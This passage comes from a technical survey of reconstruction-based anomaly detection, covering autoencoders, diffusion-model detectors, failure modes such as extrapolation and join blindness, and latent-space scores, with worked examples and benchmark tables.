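- The network is flexible enough to represent the best map.

The conclusion also applies only to the kind of damage used in training, so it is not evidence of how the network will respond to a real scratch.

An average of normal images may not be normal. For example, if a hidden stripe is equally likely to be black or white, the best repair is their average, a grey stripe that no normal image contains. Bauer points out that detection only requires the output to differ from the defect, so a blurred repair can still be good enough.

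### Why artificial damage might prepare a network for real defects

Real defects rarely look like pasted textures. Bauer explains the transfer from one to the other by contraction, meaning that the network moves any input closer to the manifold 𝓜 by at least a fixed factor:

dist(f(x̃), 𝓜) ≤ ρ · dist(x̃, 𝓜), with 0 < ρ < 1.

Bauer proves that repeated passes through the network converge to a normal image with the same intact pixels as the input if three conditions hold. The network must leave intact pixels unchanged, reduce the damaged part's distance from a normal completion by a fixed factor ρ on each pass, and make corrections no larger than some multiple of the remaining distance. If ρ is 0.5, ten passes reduce the distance about a thousandfold. The proof also assumes that the anomalous region stays the same between passes.

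An older result about denoising autoencoders suggests why training might produce contraction. Bauer and colleagues recall that, for a small noise level σ, the loss of such a network is approximately

E[‖f(x) − x‖² + σ²‖Df(x)‖²],

where Df(x) is the matrix of derivatives, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. The first term makes the network reproduce normal data, so its output has to follow movements along the manifold. The second penalises every reaction, and the cheapest reactions to give up are those to movements in the normal directions. A network that gives these up behaves much like a projection.

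Pasted textures should have a similar effect if they move images mainly in directions perpendicular to the manifold. Training uses damage at every level of transparency, so it includes inputs very close to the manifold. According to Bauer, each repair leaves fewer normal images that could lie beneath the damage, which makes the next repair more precise.

Bauer also argues that training favours networks that ignore the damage's appearance and fill the damaged area from its surroundings. An opaque patch carries no information about what it covers, so a network could exploit the patch's appearance only by memorising particular patches, which Bauer considers a less stable solution. A network that ignores the patch would treat a scratch in the same way as a pasted texture. This approach is feasible because pixels can be predicted from their neighbours, and convolutional networks are well suited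 to it because they apply the same local operations across the whole image.

This explanation is plausible but not completely proven. Bauer calls the proofs preliminary, and supports the contraction conditions with intuition and the practical rule of using textures that look clearly different from the product. The argument also depends on the network recognising a real scratch as damage, which only tests on real defects can establish.

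### Results on MVTec AD and VisA

Bauer ran such tests on MVTec AD and VisA, which together hold 16,175 images in 27 categories, training a separate network for each category. The table compares the results with those of a plain autoencoder and four stronger methods. DRAEM, PBAS and GLASS also train on artificial anomalies, while PMSR reconstructs a network's internal features. Region overlap measures how much of each outlined defect a detector covers. Average precision summarises the precision of its pixel-level detections over all thresholds. Each cell gives the MVTec AD score, then the VisA score.

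| Method | AUROC for whole images | Region overlap | Average precision for pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.630 and 0.549 | 0.694 and 0.611 | 0.230 and 0.174 |
| DRAEM | 0.980 and 0.887 | 0.913 and 0.724 | 0.684 and 0.266 |
| PBAS | 0.998 and 0.977 | 0.973 and 0.971 | not given and 0.476 |
| GLASS | 0.999 and 0.982 | 0.963 and 0.908 | not given |
| PMSR | 0.999 and 0.985 | 0.966 and 0.923 | not given |
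| Bauer | 0.999 and 0.985 | 0.965 and 0.822 | 0.786 and 0.538 |

On VisA, Bauer's network ranks nearly every defective image above nearly every normal one, while the plain autoencoder is barely better than guessing. PMSR matches Bauer's network on both VisA and MVTec AD, and GLASS matches it on MVTec AD. Bauer's network trails PBAS by 0.149 in region overlap on VisA. Bauer stresses average precision, where the network has the best of the available scores, and considers region overlap less trustworthy because it mainly rewards recall. A user who needs the full outline of each defect might reasonably prefer region overlap.

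The comparison in the table is also not tightly controlled. Bauer took recent competitors' scores from their publications, so the test conditions may differ. For some VisA categories, a separate network first removed background clutter. The plain autoencoder differs in more than its training, so the lack of repair practice may not explain its whole deficit.

### Restoring an input with a diffusion model

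A diffusion model contains a denoiser that, by Tweedie's formula, moves noisy inputs towards normal data. Two early methods used such models as detectors for whole images.

Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, wanted to avoid choosing an autoencoder's bottleneck in advance. A bottleneck that is too narrow spoils normal images, and one that is too wide lets anomalies through. In their method, DDPM-OOD, noise plays the part of the bottleneck, and the user can vary it after training. The method mixes the image x with random noise ε,

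xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 steps. It does this at 100 different steps, denoises each result back to a clean image and compares that image with the original using two distance measures. This gives 200 numbers. The method expresses each one in standard deviations from its mean on held-out normal images, and averages them.

With CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN, a set of house number photographs, as OOD data, DDPM-OOD had an AUROC of 0.979. An autoencoder scored 0.032, meaning it almost always reproduced house numbers better than normal images. In a model trained on house numbers, reproductions of house numbers kept some likeness to the original up to about step 500 or 600, while reproductions of other images began to lose it after step 100. DDPM-OOD needs a lot of computing time because even a fast version runs the network 5,050 times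 per image. Using 25 starting steps instead of 100 reduced the AUROC by only 0.006 on average.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMD (Lift, Map, Detect), which removes part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. LMD divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, hides alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern, and has a diffusion model fill them in. After each denoising step, it overwrites the visible squares with a suitably noisy copy of the original, which keeps the new content consistent with them. LMD makes ten attempts, switching which half of the squares it hides each time, and the final score is the median distance between the original and the filled-in images.

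With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, LMD scored 0.992 against SVHN but only 0.607 against CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs very similar to CIFAR-10. A detector based on distances between pretrained features scored 0.806 against CIFAR-100. In these tests, a large residual was therefore a much better sign of far-OOD data than of near-OOD data.

Both methods assume that the model pulls foreign images towards its training data. The face model in Javid and colleagues' experiment did not do this reliably, since it returned plausible house numbers. Detection can still succeed if the model reproduces foreign images less accurately than normal ones. Graham and colleagues' face model separated faces from house numbers with an AUROC of 1.00.

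Later methods need less computation. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) denoises only once and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. It uses the error to check the actions of a program that learns only from recorded behaviour. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) skips the reconstruction. It adds up the network's noise estimates over five noise levels and also measures how these estimates change between levels. This detector takes 55 milliseconds per image, against 940 for a reconstruction method, and averaged 0.833 against 0.758 on near-OOD medical images. However, it does not show where in the image the anomaly is.

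### How noise, distance and pooling change what a detector catches

The noise level σ affects which kind of anomaly leaves a large residual. For Gaussian data, an ideal denoiser removes a fraction σ²/(λ + σ²) of each coordinate, where λ is the variance along that direction, and the residual is the part removed. The horses have the following residuals.

| Noise level | Typical ordinary horse | Pegasus | Giant |
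|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| σ = 3 | 1.18 | 1.02 | 4.67 |

Pegasus stands out at low noise, but at high noise the giant stands out instead, because the denoiser pulls every horse towards the average. The same procedure can therefore reveal an on-manifold anomaly when the residual is computed at high noise. Averaging over many noise levels, as DDPM-OOD does, makes the result less dependent on the choice of any one level.

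The size and position of the hidden area matter similarly for LMD. When Liu and colleagues hid one large square in the middle of MNIST digits, the AUROC against Japanese characters fell below 0.5 because the mask removed too much of each digit for the model to restore even normal images accurately.

The distance measure can matter more than the model. With the same CIFAR-10 model and masks, Liu and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.155 against house numbers using squared pixel differences and 0.992 using LPIPS, which compares the internal features of a vision network. House numbers have simple textures, which tend to produce small pixel errors even when the reproduction is visibly wrong. LPIPS is not always better. With faces as the OOD data, Graham and colleagues obtained 0.703 using pixel differences and 0.505 using LPIPS, so they combine the two.

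Pooling combines the errors of many pixels into one score. Suppose normal images have 10,000 pixels, a total error of about 90 to 110, and no single error above 0.05. A scratch that adds 0.3 at each of 20 pixels raises the total by only 6, which is within the normal range, but raises the maximum about sixfold. A faint stain that adds 0.01 at each of 4,000 pixels raises the total by 40 but may leave the maximum unchanged. Summing is therefore better at detecting large, faint anomalies, and taking the maximum is better at detecting small, strong ones. Averaging the highest 1 per cent of errors, as Lendering and colleagues do, is a compromise between the two.

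Bauer usually sums the error map after smoothing it to suppress isolated errors. Smoothing also weakens thin defects. Averaging over squares of 3 by 3 pixels reduces the peak error of a scratch one pixel wide to a third, but leaves the interior of a broad stain at full strength.

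## Why do models sometimes reconstruct anomalies well?

If the model reproduces an anomaly accurately, no choice of noise level, distance measure or pooling will make it detectable. For example, the autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced house numbers more accurately than normal photographs.

An anomaly can have a low residual for several reasons. The learned manifold may extend beyond the normal data or fill a gap between groups of normal data. Some anomalies are also easier to reconstruct than normal inputs. These causes are worth distinguishing because most remedies address only some of them.

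### Extrapolation beyond the normal data

The sheet that PCA fits has no edges, so it contains points far from any data. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, revisit an older result to prove that PCA reproduces some of these points without error, however far away they are. Take any list c of M numbers and let a = Wc, where the columns of W are again the directions that PCA keeps. Since WᵀW is the identity, encoding a gives

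Wᵀa = WᵀWc = c,

and decoding c gives Wc, which is a again. The error is zero for every choice of c.

It remains to show that a can be far from all the training data. Let x be a training input with the mean subtracted, and Px its projection. The residual x − Px is perpendicular to the sheet, and Px − a lies within it, so by Pythagoras

‖x − a‖² = ‖x − Px‖² + ‖Px − a‖² ≥ ‖Px − a‖².

The projections of a finite training set all lie within some radius R of the mean. If c is longer than R + δ, then a is more than δ away from every projection, and therefore from every training input. This holds for any δ, however large. In the horse example, an animal at (400, 400, 0) is a hundred times as extreme as the giant, but its residual is 0, which is lower than that of an ordinary horse with a wing measurement of 0.05.

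A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum has the same defect as PCA because it learns the same subspace. Its encoder may stretch or rotate the latent coordinates, but its decoder reverses the change.

Most modern networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Bouman and Heskes suggest that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network behaves like a linear map there. Suppose normal points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1). One ReLU unit can encode them as z = max(0, x + y), and the decoder returns (z/2, z/2). This autoencoder reproduces the anomaly (1000, 1000) perfectly, so reconstruction error can't reveal it. The anomaly (−1, −1) is easier to detect because the autoencoder reconstructs it as (0, 0), with an error of 1.41.

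Bouman and Heskes looked for the same behaviour in trained networks. They drew 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution and trained a small ReLU autoencoder with one latent dimension on them. The autoencoder reconstructed points in a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the area the normal points occupied. The low-error regions outside the data were even larger when the training points followed a parabola.

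Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, largely fixed the problem for a single cloud, but with two clouds, a band of low error appeared between them. Sigmoid units also make deep networks hard to train, because a unit that has levelled off passes back almost no training signal.

### Searching a digit model for blind spots

For images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent coordinates on the digits 4, 5 and 7. Having only two coordinates let them search the whole latent plane with a grid. They decoded each grid point into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder, and measured the reconstruction error. One point outside the region of the training codes decoded to a shape that resembled none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. In a second model, trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the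 two digits had an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61.

Copying cannot be the only reason models reconstruct anomalies well. A popular explanation is that a network with many latent coordinates learns to copy its input, but the bottleneck here holds only two numbers, too few to copy 784 pixels.

The model's own decoder generated these images, so it is less surprising that the model could reproduce them. They prove that blind spots exist, but they don't show how often a real anomaly would fall in one. Extrapolation can also be useful. Another low-error region, at the edge of the 1s, contained 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which most users would want the model to accept.

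Whether the failures appeared depended on the random starting weights and on which digits counted as normal. Sometimes a low-error region disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes therefore recommend searching for low-error regions outside the data before relying on an autoencoder, using a grid if it has two latent coordinates and gradient-based optimisation if it has more.

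### Filling the gaps between groups

The blend of 0 and 1 lies between two groups of normal data. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu et al., 2026) analyses this case by treating each group as a flat subspace, which approximates a curved manifold well in a small neighbourhood. The union of the groups contains every point that belongs to at least one of them. Their join is the smallest flat subspace that contains them all, so it also contains sums of points from different groups.

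Suppose that normal data lie on the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane. The union is the two axes, and the join is the entire plane. The point (1, 1) is at distance 1 from both axes, so it is clearly abnormal. But if a linear model f reproduces both axes, then

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).

The error is zero, and the same calculation gives zero for every other point of the plane. The outputs of any linear model form a flat subspace, so a model that reproduces all the groups must also reproduce their join. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness.

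A non-linear model can reproduce both axes without reproducing the rest of the plane. It could, for example, keep whichever coordinate is larger in absolute value and set the other to zero. This would leave points on the axes unchanged but move (1, 0.8) to (1, 0), an error of 0.8. Yamaç and colleagues also prove that the union is the best possible set of outputs for a model that reproduces all normal data and always returns the nearest point it can produce, because any larger set can only bring anomalies closer to an output. Ordinary autoencoders don't necessarily return the nearest point, so for them the result describes a goal.

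In a small artificial test with two groups, Yamaç and colleagues compared three autoencoders on anomalies that lay inside the join.

| Autoencoder | Mean error, normal | Mean error, anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two latent coordinates | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| ReLU, two latent coordinates | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear, one latent coordinate | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

The ReLU network found the two groups and left the gap between them empty. Ordinary training does not guarantee this outcome.

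### Too little capacity

The one-coordinate model has the opposite problem, since it cannot reproduce even the normal data. If PCA with one component keeps the horizontal axis, it maps the normal point (0, 1) to (0, 0) and the anomaly (1, 1) to (1, 0). Both points have an error of 1, so no threshold can separate them.

When normal data form many groups, PCA can also keep the wrong directions. For example, ten equally common groups might all vary along one shared direction with variance 1, while each also varies along its own direction with variance 5. In the pooled data, the shared direction still has variance 1, but each group's own direction has a variance of only 5/10 = 0.5, because the other nine groups do not vary along it. PCA with one component therefore keeps the shared direction, even though every group varies more along its own.

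Yamaç and colleagues call this meet preference, after the meet, the set of points common to all the groups. It produces large errors on normal inputs, and a threshold high enough to accept those inputs also accepts more anomalies. When they repeated Bouman and Heskes' digit experiment with the other seven digits as anomalies, increasing capacity from two latent coordinates to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893.

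### Inputs that are easy to reproduce

A model can also reproduce an anomaly well because the anomaly has less detail to reproduce. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and measured its accuracy in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. The model scored 27.59 decibels on clean photographs and 37.01 on strongly blurred ones, so the blurred images had about a ninth of the squared error. They attribute this to the model's tendency to keep coarse patterns and lose fine detail, which a blurred image lacks. Across seven blur tests, the AUROC averaged 0.133. A plain autoencoder failed differently, by reproducing both kinds of image almost perfectly, at 63.04 and 62.72 decibels.

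Javid and colleagues give an exact account of the same effect in diffusion models. Their basic score adds noise to an input x, denoises the result, and takes the squared distance to x. Let D be the ideal denoiser for normal data and D′ the ideal denoiser for the foreign data, which serves only as a reference. For a foreign input,

x − D = (x − D′) + (D′ − D).

Because D′ is the average of all the foreign inputs that could have produced the noisy image, x − D′ averages to zero for any given noisy image. The cross term disappears when we square and average, which leaves

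error on foreign data = error of D′ on foreign data + mean squared difference between D′ and D.

Subtracting the error on normal data gives the gap that a detector relies on:

gap = (error of D′ on foreign data − error of D on normal data) + mismatch.

The mismatch can never be negative because it is the squared difference between the two denoisers. The bracket is the difference in how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise, even with the right denoiser for each, and it is negative when the foreign data are easier. If it is negative and larger in magnitude than the mismatch, the foreign inputs get lower errors than the normal ones.

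A denoiser for normal data can reconstruct foreign data more accurately than normal data when the foreign data varies less. In a one-dimensional example, normal values have mean 0 and variance 1, foreign values have mean 0 and variance 0.25, and the added noise has σ = 1. The denoiser for normal data multiplies its input by 0.5 and has an average squared error of 0.5 on normal values. The denoiser for foreign data multiplies its input by 0.2 and has an error of 0.2 on foreign values. The two outputs differ by 0.3 times the noisy input, which has variance 1.25 for foreign values, so using the normal denoiser on them adds 0.09 × 1.25 ≈ 0.11 to the error. Its total error on foreign values is therefore 0.31, compared with 0.5 on normal values.

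Javid and colleagues then measured both parts for diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using images of house numbers as the foreign data. House numbers were so much easier to denoise that the mismatch offset only 18 to 51 per cent of the difference. The theorem assumes ideal denoisers, but the sum of the two measured parts was within 8.3 per cent of the observed gap, so it describes these trained networks fairly well.

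### Halfway between two sheets

A gap between groups of normal data can make an anomaly inside it easy to denoise. In the model that Javid and colleagues study, normal data lie on two parallel sheets and OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them. The simplest version is the two-point example from earlier, where normal values are −1 and 1 and the ideal denoiser is m(x) = tanh(x/σ²). We place an anomaly at 0, add noise and denoise the result. The table gives the average squared errors, along with the average variance of the clean values that could have produced the noisy input.

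| Noise level | Error, normal | Error, anomaly | Variance, normal | Variance, anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| σ = 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

At low noise, the denoiser returns normal inputs to the right point and moves the anomaly towards one of the two normal points. At high noise, it returns something close to 0 for every input, so it reconstructs the anomaly well and both normal points badly. Javid and colleagues prove that the same reversal happens with the sheets, where reconstruction error ranks inputs correctly when the noise is small compared with the distance between the sheets, but not when it is large.

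Unlike the error, the variance is higher for the anomaly in both rows. Given a noisy input, the clean value is −1 or 1 with mean m, so its variance is 1 − m². This variance is largest when the noisy input is halfway between the two points, where noisy copies of the anomaly most often fall. Javid and colleagues prove that the average variance is higher for the OOD plane at every noise level except the extremes of no noise and pure noise.

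The variance can also be measured from the denoiser alone. The derivative of tanh(x/σ²) is (1 − m²)/σ², so multiplying it by σ² gives the variance, 1 − m². Miyasawa's identity extends this to images by replacing the single derivative with the matrix of the denoiser's derivatives. In practice, one changes the noisy image slightly and measures how much the denoiser's output changes.

The theorem supports using sensitivity to detect inputs that fall between groups, but not to detect everything that is easy to reproduce. At σ = 2 the two variances differ by only 0.03, and the difference disappears as the noise grows. In the one-dimensional example with foreign values of variance 0.25, sensitivity doesn't help at any noise level, because the denoiser halves every input and so is equally sensitive everywhere.

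### Detectors that measure sensitivity

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detects anomalies using how sensitive the denoiser's output is to changes in its input. For each noisy image, it estimates the few largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the possible clean images. These eigenvalues are the variances along the directions in which the possible clean images differ most. The method adds them up and combines the sums over several noise levels.

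The EigenScore paper's theoretical argument does not support its conclusion that foreign inputs have larger denoising errors than normal ones. The derivation shows only that a denoiser trained on normal data has a larger error on foreign data than a denoiser trained on the foreign data has. In the one-dimensional example, these two errors are 0.31 and 0.2, but the error on normal values is 0.5. The paper's experiments are better support for the method. Across 12 pairs of data sets, EigenScore averaged an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.652 for plain denoising error under the same settings.

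DUO, the detector of Javid and colleagues, keeps the reconstruction error and adds the sensitivity of an inner layer:

1. Add noise to the image, and nudge the noisy image by a small step forwards and backwards in 32 random directions.
2. Record how the activations of one inner layer change, and add up the three largest eigenvalues of these changes' covariance matrix.
3. Standardise the sensitivity and the reconstruction error on held-out normal images, and take a weighted average.

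They measure the response at an inner layer because later layers can cancel it. In their tests, the inner layers reacted more strongly to house numbers than to normal images, while the output reacted about equally or less strongly. To choose the layer without any OOD data, they rotate and flip normal images and pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals.

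Adding a misleading error to a good sensitivity score can still improve it. Let Δ_J and Δ_R be the average shifts in sensitivity and reconstruction error on OOD data, in standard deviations of the normal scores, and let ρ be the correlation of the two scores on normal data. The best weighting separates the means by d standard deviations, where

d² = Δ_J² + (Δ_R − ρΔ_J)²/(1 − ρ²).

With Δ_J = 1.5, Δ_R = −0.2 and ρ = −0.5, combining the two scores raises the separation from 1.5 to 1.63, even though the reconstruction error is on average lower for OOD images than for normal ones. The scores fluctuate in opposite directions on normal images, so averaging them cancels some of the noise. Finding the best weight requires OOD data, but DUO has to estimate its weight from normal images alone.

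The benchmark uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (faces). Each dataset serves in turn as the normal data, with the other three as anomalies. These are some of the AUROC values Javid and colleagues report.

| Normal data against OOD data | DUO | EigenScore | DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA against SVHN | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.986 | 0.810 | 0.944 |
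| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.657 | 0.642 | 0.462 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.544 | 0.427 | 0.496 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.897 | 0.838 | 0.817 |

DUO has the best average and takes 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. However, its performance is still close to chance when CIFAR-100 is normal and faces are OOD. DiffPath, a detector based on the path from image to noise, reached 0.887 on that pair.

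The size of DUO's lead is uncertain. Shoushtari and colleagues report an average of 0.869 for EigenScore on the same 12 pairs, after using validation data to tune its noise levels and the way it combines repeated measurements. That would cut the lead from 0.059 to 0.028. On near-OOD tests built from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they report an average of 0.849 for EigenScore, slightly above DUO's 0.835. The discrepancy is even larger for the inpainting method LMD. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, its original paper reports 0.992, while the DUO comparison reports 0.821. Differences in models and settings can evidently affect scores more than the choice between two detectors.

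### Pushing outputs away from perturbed inputs

DUO leaves the model as it is. Other remedies change the training so that the model stops reproducing anomalies in the first place. Yamaç and colleagues take a normal input s, perturb it to get s̃, and train the network on the loss

‖f(s̃) − s‖ + max(0, αδ − ‖f(s̃) − s̃‖), where δ = ‖s̃ − s‖.

The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, as in a denoising autoencoder or the repair training described earlier. The second pushes the output away from the perturbed input until the distance reaches αδ. For example, if the normal point (1, 0) is perturbed to (1, 0.3) and α = 1, a network that copies its input has a loss of 0.3 on each term, while one that returns (1, 0) has a loss of zero on both.

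The guarantee follows from the second term. If that term is at most ε for a given perturbed input, the reconstruction error for that input is at least αδ − ε. For the point (1, 0.3) with ε = 0.05, the error is at least 0.25. Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only perturbations sampled during training. If none of these is larger than 0.3, the network may still copy (1, 1).

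They also train a second autoencoder, with the same loss, on the latent coordinates of the first to remove abnormal regions that the first one kept. The table shows how the AUROC changed in the digit study, with 4, 5 and 7 as normal.

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nine latent coordinates, ordinary training | 0.893 |
| Pull only | 0.895 |
| Pull and push | 0.897 |
| Pull and push, with second autoencoder | 0.909 |
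| The same, with masking and a sparsity penalty | 0.929 |

Pushing alone barely helped, and the second autoencoder alone left the score unchanged at 0.893. Most of the gain came from combining them and then adding the sparsity penalty, which encourages the network to use few latent coordinates at a time. But when the normal digits were 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, the penalty lowered the combined method's AUROC from 0.816 to 0.782.

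The average also hides large differences between digits. In a separate analysis, Yamaç and colleagues flagged an image if either its pixel error or the second autoencoder's latent error was too high, with about 5 per cent false alarms overall. The pixel error caught 88 per cent of the 8s but only 12 per cent of the 1s. The latent error caught 58 per cent of the 1s, so it can detect anomalies that the pixel error misses. Even with both errors, the detector missed 87 per cent of the 9s, probably because a 9 looks so much like a 4 or a 7.

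Perturbations can help even in cases they don't cover, although no guarantee applies there. For the photographs, Yamaç and colleagues trained with artificial blur, sensor noise, resampling and JPEG compression, and tested on kinds of damage absent from training. A single autoencoder trained with pull and push had an average AUROC of 0.946 for rain and 0.967 for underwater images, while a plain one had 0.440 and 0.295. The pull-and-push autoencoder reached 0.889 on blur, which was mostly realistic motion blur. It reproduced clean photographs less accurately than the plain one, at 43.42 decibels instead of 63.04. Their main comparison for photographs doesn't include a network trained with the pull term alone, so it is unclear how much the push term contributed.

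### Memory modules and energy-based training

A memory module restricts the decoder to stored prototypes of normal data. An extreme input can then no longer produce an equally extreme code, which limits extrapolation without the need for perturbations. The module does not necessarily prevent interpolation between groups of normal data. If it can mix prototypes, averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is on neither axis. Bouman and Heskes also object that memory modules complicate training and severely reduce the ability to reproduce normal data. Yamaç and colleagues present a one-class CIFAR-10 comparison in which each class in turn is the only normal one. The memory autoencoder MemAE averaged 0.585, hardly better than a variational autoencoder at 0.583.

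Energy-based training addresses the cause more directly. An energy-based model gives each input an energy E(x) and turns it into a probability density,

p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z,

where Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible inputs. Normalised autoencoders, which Bouman and Heskes cite as a solution to filled gaps, use the reconstruction error as the energy. Suppose that input space consists of 100 equal cells and normal data occupy 10 of them. A model that has zero error on those 10 cells and very large errors elsewhere gives each normal cell a probability of 1/10. If it also has zero error on 40 empty cells, each normal cell gets only 1/50. Maximising the probability of the training data therefore penalises accurate reconstruction wherever there are no data, including far outside them.

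Nobody can compute the normalizing constant Z for images, so training instead generates negative samples, which are inputs the model currently gives low energy. It raises the energy of these samples and lowers the energy of normal data. The samples come from a random walk that drifts towards low energy, but a walk of practical length explores only a tiny part of a space with hundreds of dimensions.

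Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, start the walk where difficult anomalies are likely. Their method, manifold projection-diffusion recovery, encodes a normal input with a separately trained autoencoder, adds a little noise to the latent coordinates and decodes the result. The decoded point lies on the learned manifold but differs from the original in features such as shape or colour. From there, a short walk in the latent coordinates and another in pixel space produce a negative sample. Using several autoencoders with different numbers of latent coordinates makes the negatives more varied.

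Yoon and colleagues prove that this training recovers the correct density with any choice of autoencoder, but only under strong conditions, including unlimited data, a model family that contains the true density, and a non-zero probability of recovering any input from any noisy code. The proof also applies to the exact objective, which short walks only approximate. Finite training directly controls the energy only near the normal data and the negatives, so an anomaly far from both can still happen to have low energy.

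Results on MNIST suggest that the choice of negatives matters a lot. Yoon and colleagues report how well several detectors find a digit treated as the anomaly, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better). When the anomaly was 1, a plain autoencoder scored 0.062, the earlier energy-based model IGEBM scored 0.101, and another energy-based model, which uses latent coordinates, scored 0.336. When the anomaly was 4, 5, 7 or 9, IGEBM scored lower than the autoencoder.

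## How are on-manifold anomalies detected?

Energy-based training is meant to stop a model from reproducing anomalies. A simpler approach is to leave the model unchanged and check where an input falls in its latent space. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, added the Mahalanobis distance in latent space to the reconstruction error to catch on-manifold anomalies.

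Most detectors of on-manifold anomalies encode each normal training input as a list of latent coordinates, called its code. They fit a score to these codes and apply it to the code of each new input. All of these scores can miss Pegasus because its code is ordinary.

### Six latent scores

The Mahalanobis distance fits one Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the normal codes and measures how far a new code z is from its centre:

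D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

In PCA coordinates, Σ is diagonal and D² is the squared latent distance computed earlier for the horses. Σ has no inverse if there are fewer training codes than coordinates. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) adds a multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to Σ before inverting it, so that the variance in every direction is at least λ.

A Gaussian mixture uses several Gaussians instead of one. Its density is

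p(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ), with weights πₖ that add up to 1,

and the anomaly score is −log p(z). The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. It works out how much each Gaussian is responsible for each code, then refits each Gaussian to the codes it is responsible for.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from z to its k-th nearest normal code or, in some versions, the average distance to the k nearest. It requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of normal codes.

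The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around z with the density around its neighbours. Define the reach from z to a neighbour o as the larger of two distances: the one between them, and the one from o to its own k-th neighbour. The local density ℓ(z) is 1 divided by the average reach from z to its k neighbours, and

LOF(z) = (average ℓ of the k neighbours) / ℓ(z).

A value near 1 means z is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a large value means it is much more isolated than they are.

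Each tree in an isolation forest cuts a random coordinate at a random value between the smallest and largest values among the training codes, then repeats this in each part until every training code is alone. If isolating a new code takes h cuts on average over many trees, and c is the average expected for a training set of that size, the code's score is 2^(−h/c), so codes that need fewer cuts get higher scores.

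A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal codes zᵢ. It computes

f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ|z − zᵢ|²) − ρ

and flags z if f(z) is negative. Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ, while the user sets γ and ν. A large γ makes the boundary follow the codes closely, and ν is an upper limit on the share of training codes left outside.

### Two groups and a gap

Suppose a model has one latent coordinate and ten normal inputs. Five form a tight group at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and five form a loose group at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The model then receives three new inputs at 5 (in the gap between the groups), 3 (just outside the tight group) and 13 (just outside the loose group).

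The ten codes have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.12, so the Mahalanobis distance of the gap point is |5 − 6|/4.12 = 0.24. Every normal code has a larger distance. The single Gaussian peaks in the gap, where there are no data, so points there get the most normal scores.

With k = 2, the gap point's nearest-neighbour score is 2.9, its distance to the code at 2.1. No normal code scores above 2. The table gives the other results, using k = 2 for LOF and one Gaussian per group for the mixture model.

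| Code | Mahalanobis | Second neighbour | LOF | Mixture, −log p | Average cuts to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight group | 0.92 to 1.02 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.67 to 1.25 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 3.5 to 4.4 |
| Loose group | 0.48 to 1.45 | 1 to 2 | 0.67 to 1.25 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| 5, in the gap | 0.24 | 2.9 | 19.0 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| 3, near the tight group | 0.73 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 14.2 | 3.5 |
| 13, near the loose group | 1.70 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

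LOF and the nearest-neighbour score treat the input at 3 differently. Its second neighbour is only 0.9 away, which is closer than the second neighbour of any member of the loose group, so a single distance threshold that accepts the loose group would also accept this input. LOF flags it because its neighbours are far more crowded than it is.

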